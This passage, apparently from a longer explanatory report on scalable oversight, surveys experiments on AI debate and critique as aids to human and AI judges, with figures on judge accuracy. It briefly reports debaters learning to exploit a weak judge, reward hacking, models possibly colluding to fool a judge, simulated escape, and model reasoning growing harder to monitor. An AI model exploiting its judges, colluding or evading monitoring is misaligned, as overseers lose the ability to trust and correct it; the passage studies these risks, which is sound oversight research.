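In the game that favours the overseer, two stages work better than one, but four work slightly worse than two because there are more chances to fail. In the even game, extra stages only make oversight more likely to fail. The 400-point estimates for the four real games are already based on the best number of stages, so changing that number would not improve them.

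These estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues instructed models to play the deceptive roles, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. The researchers also assume that debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. Pretending to escape in a story is also much easier than escaping. The study gives better evidence about the direction of the trend than about the chance of failure in any real system.

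### Later experiments

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps people give up false beliefs. Their 507 participants judged statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and "mirror life". Roughly half started with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant judged one debate. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

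Participants chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Debate clearly helped more, but about half of the gain only brought participants up to the 50% expected from random guessing. Weighted voting by several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

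AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. When groups of similar judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong answer. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed. This is a reason to be cautious about chains of oversight in which all the judges are similar AI models.

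*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain why debate works in some cases and not in others. The paper tested debate on code and logic problems with answers that a program could verify. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In two pairings where the critic was no better than the judge, debate had no effect, and the judge checked far fewer claims for itself once a critic had spoken. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

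*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judges but worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreement that the models reached step by step than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. People overseeing far more capable systems would be in the position of the weakest judges, and would also rely on those systems not to agree on something false.

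Training systems through debate adds a further risk, because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues' review describes one experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. These findings are compatible because a debater can catch some of its opponent's tricks while learning its own.

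Overseers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

### Judging values as well as facts

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. A value learner's mistakes are partly factual, and critiques could help a great deal with the factual part. If the household robot proposed a plan to clear the desk, the owner might not realise that it involved shredding her papers. A critic would only have to point this out, and she could check it by reading the plan. She wouldn't need help to know that she objected.

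A critic can help less when everyone agrees on what the plan would do but the owner is unsure whether she wants it. Two debaters could give her the best reasons on each side, but they could also change her preferences. Afterwards, there would be no known right answer for checking whether the debate had corrected the robot's estimate of her values or changed her values to match that estimate.
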